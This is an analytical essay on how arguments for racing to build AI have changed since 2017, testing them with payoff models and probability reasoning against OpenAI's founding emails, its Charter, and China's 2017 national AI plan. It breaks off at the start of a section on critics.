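# How the Case for Building AI Faster Has Changed Since 2017

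## What an argument for racing claims, and how to test whether it follows the evidence

Since 2017, company heads, legislators and officials in the United States have often defended developing artificial intelligence quickly by pointing to a competitor. They argue that powerful AI is coming whatever anyone does and that somebody dangerous may build it first, so their own side should hurry. The dangerous party may be a rival company, the Chinese government, or unnamed criminals and terrorists. An argument of this form is a race rationale. Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work, and frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

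Two statements by the same man, nine years apart, show the pattern. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The two men helped to found OpenAI that December. In July 2024, as OpenAI's chief executive, Altman published an op-ed in The Washington Post in which the feared winner was an authoritarian government. The world could have AI led by the United States and its allies or AI led by such governments, and "there is no third option", he wrote, as quoted by Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’*. The threat had changed and the advice, that the right people should get there first, had not. (Neither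 statement should stand for his present view. By the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Altman had talked with the White House about building tools to "pace" AI development.)

He could reasonably draw the same conclusion from two threats. But this raises the question of what, if anything, would have led him to a different one, and answering it requires examining each part of his argument separately.

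### The premises

The conclusion that we should hurry follows only if five premises are true: there is a rival; its victory would do serious harm; it is close enough to win; extra speed on our side would change who wins; and the alternatives, an agreement with the rival or going slower, would be worse than racing. Altman's two statements cover these premises unevenly.

| Premise | Email to Musk, May 2015 | Op-ed, July 2024 |
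|---|---|---|
| Who the rival is | Google | Authoritarian governments, with Russia and China as examples |
| What harm its victory does | Not stated | They would force companies to share user data, spy on their citizens and build new cyberweapons |
| How close it is | Not stated | The US leads, but continued leadership is "far from guaranteed" |
| What extra speed achieves | Someone other than Google is first | The US and its allies keep their lead, with more data centers, power plants and security |
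| Why delay or agreement is worse | Nobody can stop AI development anyway | "No third option" |

The email was a short note to a possible backer, so what it leaves out is weak evidence. The op-ed is fuller, though it offers little for the last row. Altman dismissed the middle ground in a sentence, but Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) reported that he also raised the idea of an international body for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

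*Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, relays a better defense of the fifth premise from the blogger Scott Alexander. He argues that if people worried about safety try to slow AI down, they will mostly slow the United States, and developers elsewhere will take the lead. His argument depends on whether a given slowdown would constrain only the United States or developers elsewhere too, which can be investigated.

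*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the view it opposes from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; whoever alone controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else; national security depends on who gets that advantage; and some other actor is racing or soon will be. Without the second assumption, the loser can catch up later, and coming second does about as much harm as it would in any other industry. The paper also separates the claim that racing serves a nation's own interest from the moral claim that the world is better off if that nation wins. The moral claim needs evidence about how each winner would behave, which is harder to get than evidence about who is ahead.

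Race rationales fall into three kinds, according to the feared winner. The feared winner is another company in a rival-laboratory rationale, as in 2015, and a government, usually China's, in a rival-state rationale. In a bad-actor rationale it is an unnamed party, such as terrorists, adversaries or "others". The kinds can blend. In the 2024 op-ed, Altman wrote of "nations or movements that don't share our values", which could include nearly anybody. The kind of rationale determines what an outsider can check. Outsiders can estimate the capability gap between two companies or two countries, meaning how far one side's best models trail the other's in months or benchmark points. Nobody can measure how far "others" trail, so almost no finding can support or undermine the third premise of a bad-actor rationale.

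A speaker should also be able to state the win condition, meaning what would count as having won. Speakers differ on it a good deal. In its AI Action Plan of 2025, the White House wrote that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", which describes a contest for market share with no end date. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not call that a race, since a race needs a goal state and "there is no GDP race". The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, go further and doubt that AI has a finish line, because knowledge spreads to competitors. For example, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking equipment have lasted decades, which they attribute to factories and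 tacit skill. They also concede that an AI able to improve itself might compound its lead, though they expect diminishing returns. If they are wrong about the returns, there may be a finish line.

The win condition has a counterpart, the expiry condition, which is a finding that would end the case for speed by the speaker's own argument. The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Hitler would get one first. Germany decided against a full bomb program in 1942 and surrendered in May 1945, but the Americans continued after their original reason had lapsed, testing their bomb that July and using it in August. At least one AI company has written down an expiry condition in advance. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and gave "a better-than-even chance" of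 that project's success as a typical trigger. The promise had a loophole, since OpenAI would itself judge whether the other project was safety-conscious enough, but it was still more definite than most. A statement of principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 does not mention stepping aside, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

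### Moving fast and being in a race

Many companies are building AI as fast as they can, but Katja Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that this does not mean each of them has to. Her example is a room full of champions playing aggressive chess, which is a bad strategy because all the prizes are for checkers. She also describes several cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can, with nobody sure whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. In an earlier essay in Time, she used the example of people on thin ice, where one person's sprint may drown everyone.

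The distinction matters because people use the claim "we are in a race" to justify imposing large risks on bystanders and giving up on coordination. Both justifications require competitors to have the incentives of a race, which they may not have even if they are all working hard.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write the racers' own view as a table of payoffs. If both sides hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing is then the better move whatever the other side does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0), yet both finish with 2 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. They then cut the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers, but racing is still the better move, since 1 beats 0. Their case against racing rests instead on the claim that a country can influence whether its opponent races.

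A post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), changes the payoff for racing alone. Let q be the chance that whoever builds a superintelligent AI loses control of it and everyone suffers a catastrophe of size D, and let W be the gain from winning safely. If both sides pause, nothing happens, and each gets 0. A side that builds alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD, which is worse than 0 once

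q > W / (W + D).

Above that line the game is a stag hunt, in which each side does best to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds. The line is at 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 50 percent if it is equally bad. One reader commented that the people making the decision might see the gain as enormous, since they could hope that a superintelligent AI would spare them aging and death, and that would raise the line.

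In this model the harm of losing does not appear in the formula, so fear of the rival cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But that harm still matters when one side is unsure what the other will do, so the result weakens the case for racing less than it seems to. Suppose W = 1, D = 9 and q = 0.2, the harm of losing to a rival's safe AI is 1, and each side is equally likely to win if both build. Pausing is then the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is at least 44 percent likely to pause. Doubling the harm of losing raises that threshold to about 55 percent. The more each side fears losing, the more trust an agreement requires, which makes verification the main problem.

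A reader of *AI as a Trojan horse race* drew a blunter conclusion from similar payoffs, that a rational player either plays as hard as possible or finds a way to stop the game. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organization RAND, models two countries and finds a comparable dividing line. Countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of haste. Otherwise, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country develops AGI, so it cannot help determine whether a finish line exists.

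### Could the evidence have lowered the fear?

News most often bears on the third premise, that the rival is close, and probability theory limits how anyone may treat that news. One's belief before seeing the evidence must equal the average of the beliefs one would hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) introduces this rule with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described their accusers' reasoning. The accusers took a woman's fear as proof of guilt, but they also took calm as proof, because witches put on a bold front. The rule forbids this, since if fear makes guilt more likely, calm must make it less likely.

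Let H be "the rival is close". An analyst gives H a probability of 0.5 and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that a strong rival model appears this year. If its appearance would raise H to 0.8, then

0.5 = 0.8 × 0.3 + P(H | no strong model) × 0.7,

and so a year without a strong model must lower H to (0.5 − 0.24) / 0.7, or about 0.37. The fall is smaller than the rise because a quiet year was the likelier outcome all along. An analyst who would jump to 0.8 on a release but stay at 0.5 through a quiet year is averaging 0.59, and should have started there.

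The usual reply, that a quiet year means nothing because the rival works in secret, can be right only for someone who expected the silence. If they gave a public release a 0.05 chance, a quiet year lowers the probability of H only from 0.5 to about 0.48. Someone who predicted a strong model and brought up secrecy only after none appeared is reasoning like Spee's accusers, who treated any outcome as evidence of guilt.

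People sometimes pass this test. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles within a few years. In 1961, a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, while the United States had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had worked on the threat for years, later wrote that the count had disproved the premise of that work.

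Public arguments are hard to test because we normally hear how a speaker responds to only one outcome. A strong model either appears or doesn't, and nobody records what the speaker would have said in the other case. The best material is a forecast made beforehand, or a single event that many people had to respond to, such as the Chinese lab DeepSeek's 2025 releases.

### Could the conclusion have changed?

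Suppose a speaker does revise the estimate of the rival and still recommends speed. This may be perfectly sound. Let p be the chance that slowing down forfeits the lead, L the loss if the rival wins, and r the added accident cost of going fast. Speed is then worth pL − r. With L = 10 and r = 2:

| p | pL − r | Does speed pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0 | Break-even |
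| 0.1 | −1 | No |

Someone whose p falls from 0.6 to 0.3 after a rival stumbles can go on recommending speed in good faith. But the margin by which pL exceeds r has shrunk by three quarters, and we would expect the speaker to admit this or accept less risk for the sake of speed. The speaker can also give a numerical expiry condition, since the recommendation flips at p = r/L, which is 0.2 here. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as Arbel and Tokson quote him. Alignment means that an AI acts as its makers intend. Hegseth's statement amounts to claiming that pL exceeds r, but it includes no values for p, L or r, so listeners can't tell what would reverse it.

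Nobody knows these values, so the formula is most useful for showing where people disagree. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that r grows with speed, because if racing doubles the pace, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. If r is 4, the threshold moves to 0.4, and going faster is no longer worthwhile at p = 0.3. Defenders of racing answer that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so slowing the models also slows safety work. If they are right, r would stay lower.

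The formula also favors speed by assuming that going fast secures the lead. If leads are as hard to keep as Arbel and Tokson believe, a country may sprint and lose its lead anyway. Suppose the probability of losing the lead is 0.6 for a country that slows down and 0.45 for one that sprints. Speed then reduces that probability by 0.15, a benefit of 1.5, which is less than the harm of 2.

### When the argument changes

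The tests apply to one speaker at a time. If most of the people quoted in one year fear Google and most of those quoted five years later fear China, the newspapers may have quoted different people, none of whom changed their opinion. Only statements by the same person or institution at different dates can show a change of mind.

A shift in the reasons given for racing has several possible explanations. The speaker may have learned something, in which case there should be facts that were new at the time and a matching change in the recommendation. The audience may have changed, and the speaker may be choosing a reason the new audience cares about. If so, the older reason should still appear when the speaker addresses other audiences. Or a premise may have failed, and the speaker may have replaced it to keep the same conclusion, without anyone mentioning the failure.

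Altman's two statements at least come from the same person, but his audience changed from a wealthy acquaintance to Washington, and so did his requests. In 2015 he wanted help with a new laboratory. In 2024 he asked for data centers, power plants and clarity about export controls, the US rules on selling advanced chips abroad. He also told Axios that state governments must do more to provide "data centers and power and water and manufacturing". GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* noted an undertone in the op-ed that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, wrote that over the previous two years leading laboratories and their investors had moved from talking about shared benefit to talking about zero-sum competition, a framing that mobilizes government support.

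Altman may also have changed his argument because he learned something new. As evidence, his op-ed cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner in AI would "become the ruler of the world" and China's plan to lead the field by 2030. Both date from 2017, after the email but seven years before the op-ed. It would help to know whether he was already making the argument about China before he had a reason to ask for power plants.

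## The first rival was another laboratory: OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2015–2019

Altman was reportedly warning officials about China as early as 2017, when he was already asking Washington for money, though not yet for power plants. But the first rival he named was a company, and we have his own emails about it. Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI, and the case made many of the founders' messages public. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, combines them with others that OpenAI published itself. Both sides had reasons to release messages selectively, and some passages are redacted, so the emails are better evidence of what the founders argued than of what they left out.

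### From "it will happen anyway" to "it should be us"

In his May 2015 email, Altman went straight from the claim that nobody could stop AI to asking whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The case for such a project also depends on several other claims, and the founders had much better evidence for some than for others.

Altman's only support for his claim that AI was inevitable was that he had been thinking about it. He may well have been right that nobody could prevent AI forever, but a new laboratory could still make it arrive sooner and add a competitor, and he discussed neither effect. One reader of the emails argued that OpenAI's founding intensified the race for AGI, in which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had previously had no real competition. Altman did think some control over AI was possible. He promised in the same email that the new laboratory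 would support all regulation, although a month later he advised holding back a letter about regulation until the laboratory was running.

OpenAI's founders had figures to support their claim that Google was ahead. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had come from Google, estimated that Google Brain, a Google AI group separate from DeepMind, had about 100,000 graphics chips and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. He called this a lead of one or two orders of magnitude over anyone, but by his own figures Google Brain had only five to seven times as many chips as Facebook. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, reported that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference, while the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. He also put DeepMind's operating expenses for 2016 at about $250 million. By comparison, Musk gave OpenAI less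 than $45 million and other donors gave it over $90 million while it was a nonprofit, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024).

By these figures Google had the most resources, but the founders were guessing about how close it was to building AGI. In February 2016 Musk thought DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. Sutskever wrote in July 2017 that computers might be fast enough in as little as four years, and that finding the right algorithm would take another two to four. That put AGI at 2023 to 2025 at the earliest. In the same email he expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years.

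The evidence that a Google victory would do serious harm was even weaker. Musk wrote in February 2016 that it would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy", but he did not explain what he based this description on. In a later interview, he said that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had not taken AI safety seriously enough in their late-night conversations. If his memory is accurate, that is a real reason to worry about Google, but it is little evidence about Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief, whom OpenAI's founders had come to fear by 2017. A reader of the archive found that fear strange, since Hassabis seems to hold ordinary humanist values.

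The founders' main argument for why OpenAI would be better than DeepMind was that it would spread the technology widely. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote in a 2016 draft reply to Wired that many agents of about equal capability could keep any one bad actor in check. Altman had earlier proposed that a foundation own the technology and that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use it whenever it was not obvious what would be good for the world. That arrangement would have been better than control by one person, but it fell far short of spreading the technology widely.

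### The "AGI dictatorship"

In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. Musk wanted initial control, which he said would soon shrink to about a quarter of the influence on a large board. Sutskever and Brockman replied that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis could create one, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

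Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes the phrase as evidence of Musk's fear of DeepMind. That is fair, but in the letter Sutskever and Brockman used it to argue against Musk. They had noticed that if the danger is one person controlling AGI, replacing Hassabis with a friend does not remove it. They also had doubts about Altman, and told him that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

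I think this is the best reasoning about rivals in the emails, because the people who wrote it had the same fear about their own side.

Less than two years after OpenAI was founded, two of its founders were unsure that it would be safe for their own laboratory to win, which also weakened the case for hurrying.

### What Musk did with the evidence

Musk's rule was that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This can make sense as a precaution, but someone who deliberately overestimates a rival can't then use that estimate to find out whether the race is still worth running.

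Musk's low estimate of OpenAI's chances eventually led him to give up. After Karpathy's message of January 2018, Musk wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google", and saw no way forward without a large expansion of OpenAI, Tesla's AI work, or both. Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which could pay for the research by selling self-driving cars. Musk agreed, though he thought that even then OpenAI had only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google. He left the board that February. In December he wrote that OpenAI had a 0 percent chance of being relevant without a dramatic change, and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately "or forget it".

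Musk's view that OpenAI could not catch up with Google DeepMind suggests when the case for racing would stop applying. If a lab cannot afford to move fast enough to change who wins, the case fails, however frightening the rival is. OpenAI's remaining leaders looked at the same gap and decided to raise the billions of dollars needed to close it. In March 2019 Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of a new "capped-profit" company, which would let investors earn up to a fixed multiple of their money. The remaining leaders were right that OpenAI could catch up.

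While OpenAI was trying to beat Google, it also depended on Google for computing. In December 2018, Altman mentioned that he was working on a deal to move that computing to Microsoft.

### How China entered

On 21 July 2017, Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a New York Times article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and that this was "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed completely. Musk did not say what the course was, and redactions hide Brockman's proposal. But eight days earlier, Brockman had reported Musk's view that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure, so China may have been an extra reason for a change they already had in mind. If Musk was right that China would try to steal OpenAI's work, OpenAI needed better security, and faster research would only have given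 China more to steal.

The more serious claim appeared in The New Yorker in April 2026. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. When officials asked for his source, he replied, "I've heard things." In *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, Kanchwala (2026) writes that Altman repeated the claim at several meetings and promised proof that he never provided. An official who looked into it told The New Yorker that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

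This is one magazine's reporting, and the retellings add no independent confirmation. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, writes that the official concluded Altman had made it all up, which goes further than the words Landymore quotes. Altman may have believed a rumor, and neither writer reports a reply from him on this point. Still, he was asking for billions, so it was up to him to produce evidence, and on this account he never did. He could have cited a real Chinese plan once Beijing published it that July. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* identifies that plan as the source of American fears of losing an AI race. But a public plan to lead an industry by 2030 is much weaker support for an emergency request than a secret crash program would have been.

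The report also bears on why Altman's argument changed between 2015 and 2024. On WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that in Altman's comparisons with the atomic bomb, China stood in for the Nazis "in a national security context" and Google did in a corporate one. Kanchwala adds that Altman stressed national competition to officials, and the dangers of AGI and the need for international coordination to people worried about safety. If this is right, Altman cited both rivals in the same period, to different listeners, rather than replacing Google with China, as one would expect if the audience explains the change. He could have been sincere each time, since intelligence officers have little reason to care which American company wins. But it is harder to believe that he began citing China because of something he learned after 2017.

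The magazine also describes a 2017 proposal that people inside OpenAI called the "countries plan". Page Hedley, a policy and ethics adviser, had presented ways to avoid an arms race, including an international body for cooperation on AI safety. Brockman reportedly proposed the opposite, that OpenAI make money by setting governments, including China's and Russia's, against each other, possibly in a bidding war. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the plan as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation has to fund the company, which "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous".

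OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous". According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, the company says people at most "batted around" high-level ideas for encouraging cooperation between nations. The New Yorker says it reviewed documents from the time, and that the plan was popular with executives, who dropped it only after employees talked of quitting. Marantz said on the radio that one defense was that OpenAI had talked about giving the technology to those countries, not selling it.

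If the magazine is right, OpenAI would have created a rivalry between governments and collected money from it, whereas the usual argument for racing treats that rivalry as a fact that a company has to respond to. The plan also fits badly with the warning to the intelligence officials, because someone who believed that a Chinese victory would be a disaster would not invite China to bid. Altman reportedly gave the warning and Brockman reportedly proposed the plan, so the inconsistency may only show that OpenAI's leaders had not agreed on whom they feared.

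### The promise to stop

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018 (Willison, 2026). Altman had sent Musk a draft the week before, and Musk replied, "Sounds fine." In June 2015 Altman had described the mission as creating "the first general AI", but in the Charter OpenAI said it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI, so it could now succeed even if another lab built AGI first.

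OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival and start helping it because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". The rival had to be "value-aligned" as well as safety-conscious, and the promise would typically take effect when the rival had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

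This condition would end the race only if the rival were a good one, and OpenAI's founders had started the laboratory because they thought the leading rival was a bad one. Seven months before the Charter, Sutskever and Brockman had written that they feared an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis. Unless they had changed their minds, DeepMind was both the laboratory most likely to come close to AGI and the one they were least likely to call value-aligned. If DeepMind did not qualify, its getting close to AGI would have been a reason for OpenAI to go faster.

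The clause is also weakest when a race is close, which is when the temptation to skip safety work is strongest. If OpenAI and a careful rival each had a 60 percent chance of success within two years, both would pass the typical threshold. But the promise applies only to a project that gets close "before we do", so OpenAI could keep competing without breaking it.

The best evidence of who could trigger the clause is the draft announcement of March 2019. Under the draft, investors and employees would sign agreements that put the Charter ahead of their financial interests, and the nonprofit's board would control the company. Only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Halting work to help a competitor would presumably be such a decision, so those directors could have forced a halt, while a rival or a government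 could only have asked for one. The draft also said that OpenAI would merge with a value-aligned organization to avoid a race, even if investors got nothing.

Another passage of the Charter supports speed without naming any rival. It says OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over AGI. A laboratory that follows this advice has to stay near the front until another project triggers the Charter's promise to stop competing, and by then it will have the most invested in winning. The promise was easy to make in 2018, when hardly anyone expected OpenAI to have to keep it.

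It never did, at least under that text. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the clause, but Euronews (2026) interprets the April 2026 principles as dropping it. In those principles, *Our principles*, which he alone signed, Altman (2026) expects that OpenAI will at times collaborate with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before going further. He also promises to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but the document does not explain what happened to the old commitment.

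### GPT-2 and the malicious user

The founders had also worried from early on about people they could not identify. In January 2016 Musk forwarded an email from a correspondent who argued that publishing AI research openly might make the world less safe. Sutskever largely agreed, writing that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, and AI can improve very suddenly, then publishing everything helps "someone unscrupulous" with a lot of hardware. He wrote that OpenAI should become less open as AI came closer, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for now because it helped with recruiting. In its Charter, OpenAI likewise expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

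In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write fluent passages of text, because it feared malicious uses. It then released the model in stages. OpenAI was delaying because of unnamed bad actors, whom people in other arguments have given as a reason to hurry.

OpenAI delayed the model's release but did not slow its research. In the draft announcement of March 2019, Altman described the laboratory's development program as continuing "at increased pace and scale". Withholding a model could also help OpenAI compete with Google. A year earlier, Karpathy had warned that a laboratory too poor to compete might be helping Google "for free" by publishing its research, since Google could copy any advance and apply it at larger scale. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was publishing less to guard against criminals or competitors, and it may have been guarding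 against both.

In his 2026 principles, Altman calls the worry that delayed GPT-2's release "misplaced" in retrospect. But he credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, its term for releasing successively more capable models so that society can adjust to each one.

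## The national AI plans of 2017 and how Washington read China's

In 2017, several governments published national plans for AI, most of which had little to do with outcompeting rivals. Canada's plan, published in March, mainly provided C$125 million for research institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto and for professors to staff them. The same month, Japan published a roadmap for using AI in industry, health care and transport. In October, the United Arab Emirates announced a strategy centered on public services and appointed a minister for AI.

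The Chinese plan that Musk and Altman both brought up is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, released it on July 20.

### What the State Council wrote

Creemers, Webster and colleagues translated the State Council's whole plan into English within two weeks of its release (*Full Translation*, 2017). The plan set out three steps, each with a target for China's position in the world and the size of its AI industry.

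| By | Position in the world | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "In step with globally advanced levels" | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | Theories, technologies and applications lead the world, and China is its "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

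A trillion yuan was then about $150 billion. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report from Oxford University, used a market researcher's estimate that the core industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017. On that estimate, the industry had to grow tenfold to meet the 2020 target, or about 115 percent a year. The later targets require only about 20 percent a year. Ding also points out that the line between core and related industries is unclear, so whether China met a target would depend partly on what officials chose to count.

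The State Council's plan defines success in commercial terms. China could meet every output target without having the world's best AI model, and the plan does not mention AGI. The closest passage calls for research on systems that combine people and machines, whose learning and reflection would "approach or exceed human intelligence levels", but this is one phrase in a document that also covers fisheries, elder care and courts. The omission proves little, because a government pursuing AGI in secret would also leave it out of a public plan. Still, the plan does not support Altman's reported claim of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project".

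China's 2017 plan acknowledged that the country was behind in AI. It claimed a world lead in speech and image recognition and second place in the number of papers and patents, but it also said that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

Defense is one of the plan's six main tasks. The State Council wanted AI to support military command, war-gaming and equipment, with regular channels between universities, companies and arms makers. The section is short and names no weapons. The passages on governing China's own population are more worrying. The State Council expected AI to let officials "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and to play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable. These passages are better evidence than the industry targets for the claim that Chinese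 leadership in AI would be bad for freedom, although Beijing could do all this at home without leading the world in AI.

On safety, the State Council promised ethical norms in some areas by 2020 and the ability to assess and control AI's security risks by 2025. It wanted developers to be accountable for their designs and regulators to supervise how people used the products. It also promised to work with other countries on common problems, including what the translators call "robot alienation". Promising to cooperate is as easy as promising to lead the world by 2030, so a reader who takes the 2030 goal at face value needs a reason to dismiss the promise to cooperate.

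The State Council also justified the plan as part of a race. It wrote that the major developed countries were treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and security, and that China therefore had to "firmly seize the strategic initiative". Ding traces some of this urgency to March 2016, when AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Two professors who advised on the plan called this a "Sputnik moment". Analysts also noticed that the plan resembled three reports on AI from the Obama administration. Ding warns that Americans may be too ready to assume that China reacts to events as they would. If he is right about the influences, though, American progress helped produce the plan that Americans then cited as a reason to speed up.

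### How such a plan works

A State Council plan of this kind mainly signals to other officials what the leadership will reward. This one had no total budget. Ministries were to use existing funds and attract private money, and an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology was to oversee the work. When that office opened a few months later, 15 agencies had a role in carrying out the plan. The industry ministry, which the State Council had not mentioned, issued its own three-year plan in December, with "concrete metrics" for 2020, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). The science ministry picked Baidu to lead national work on self-driving cars, Alibaba on smart cities, Tencent on medical imaging, and the speech-recognition company iFlytek on voice.

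Local governments and investors also backed AI, some of them before the plan appeared. The city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan's release. Bloomberg's *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017) reported that shares in one Chinese technology company, CSG Smart Science & Technology, rose by as much as 9.3 percent after the plan came out. Ding concludes that agencies, companies, laboratories and cities were each pursuing their own interests, which differs from the picture of a single national effort under central command.

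The targets in China's plan are hard to interpret. The European Chamber's *China's AI Ambitions* observes that State Council papers tend to mobilize local governments and companies quickly but don't guarantee success. Such papers also give every official and company a reason to call existing work AI. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) remarked that every mid-sized technology company seemed to want to show off a self-driving car.

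China's record with earlier technologies, which Ding also reviews, was mixed. Between 2014 and June 2017, the number of Chinese machines among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers rose from 76 to 159, while the American number fell from 232 to 168. After years of state support, however, China's chip factories met less than 13 percent of the country's demand. Biotechnology had been a priority since the 1980s, yet China discovered only 2.5 percent of the world's new drug molecules between 2007 and 2015, compared with 56.3 percent for the United States. Given this record, a careful reader in 2017 could have expected a great deal of spending and activity in AI without being sure that China would lead.

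### From target to forecast

In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that the leader in AI would rule the world, a remark Altman later quoted. In the same talk he said that nobody should have a monopoly on AI, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it led. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that his view about the leader in AI had become commonplace in the world's capitals. Putin was talking about how much the leader would gain, and offered no argument for it. His remark is not evidence of how close China was, though it does suggest that the head of a nuclear power might take the potential gain seriously.

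Two months later, Eric Schmidt warned Washington that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. Schmidt was executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and advised the Pentagon; he later chaired the commission on AI that Congress created. That same autumn, OpenAI's founders were warning each other about Google.

Schmidt used the State Council's three dates but turned its goals into a forecast. He also made the 2025 goal stronger. The State Council hoped to lead in only "some technologies and applications" by then.

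A goal is weak evidence that its author will reach it, because governments that are going to fail publish goals as well. Suppose an analyst in early 2017 gives China a 0.3 chance of drawing level by 2020. A China on course to do so would publish such a plan with probability 0.9, and a China not on course with probability 0.7, since it would want to catch up even more. The plan's appearance then raises the estimate to

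0.27 / (0.27 + 0.49) ≈ 0.36.

That is a reason to pay more attention, but it falls well short of a forecast that China will be level in three years.

Schmidt could have defended his forecast without citing China's plan. At the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research meeting, the American share of presentations fell from 55.2 percent in 2010 to 48.4 percent in 2015, while the Chinese share rose from 12.1 to 20.5 percent. If both trends had continued at the same rate, China would have caught up in about 2024. That is later than Schmidt predicted, and the figures measure the quantity of research presented, not its quality, but a forecast of parity within a decade was reasonable.

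Unlike most people who warn about a rival, he also gave dates, so anyone could later check whether he was right. He proposed more federal money for basic research and easier immigration for researchers. These remedies were less risky than many later proposals, and would probably have been good policy even if China had been far behind.

### What the critics disputed

Ding disputed the premise that China was close. He scored each country on four drivers of AI progress, as a percentage of the world total, and averaged the four scores. The table gives the average of his measures for each driver.

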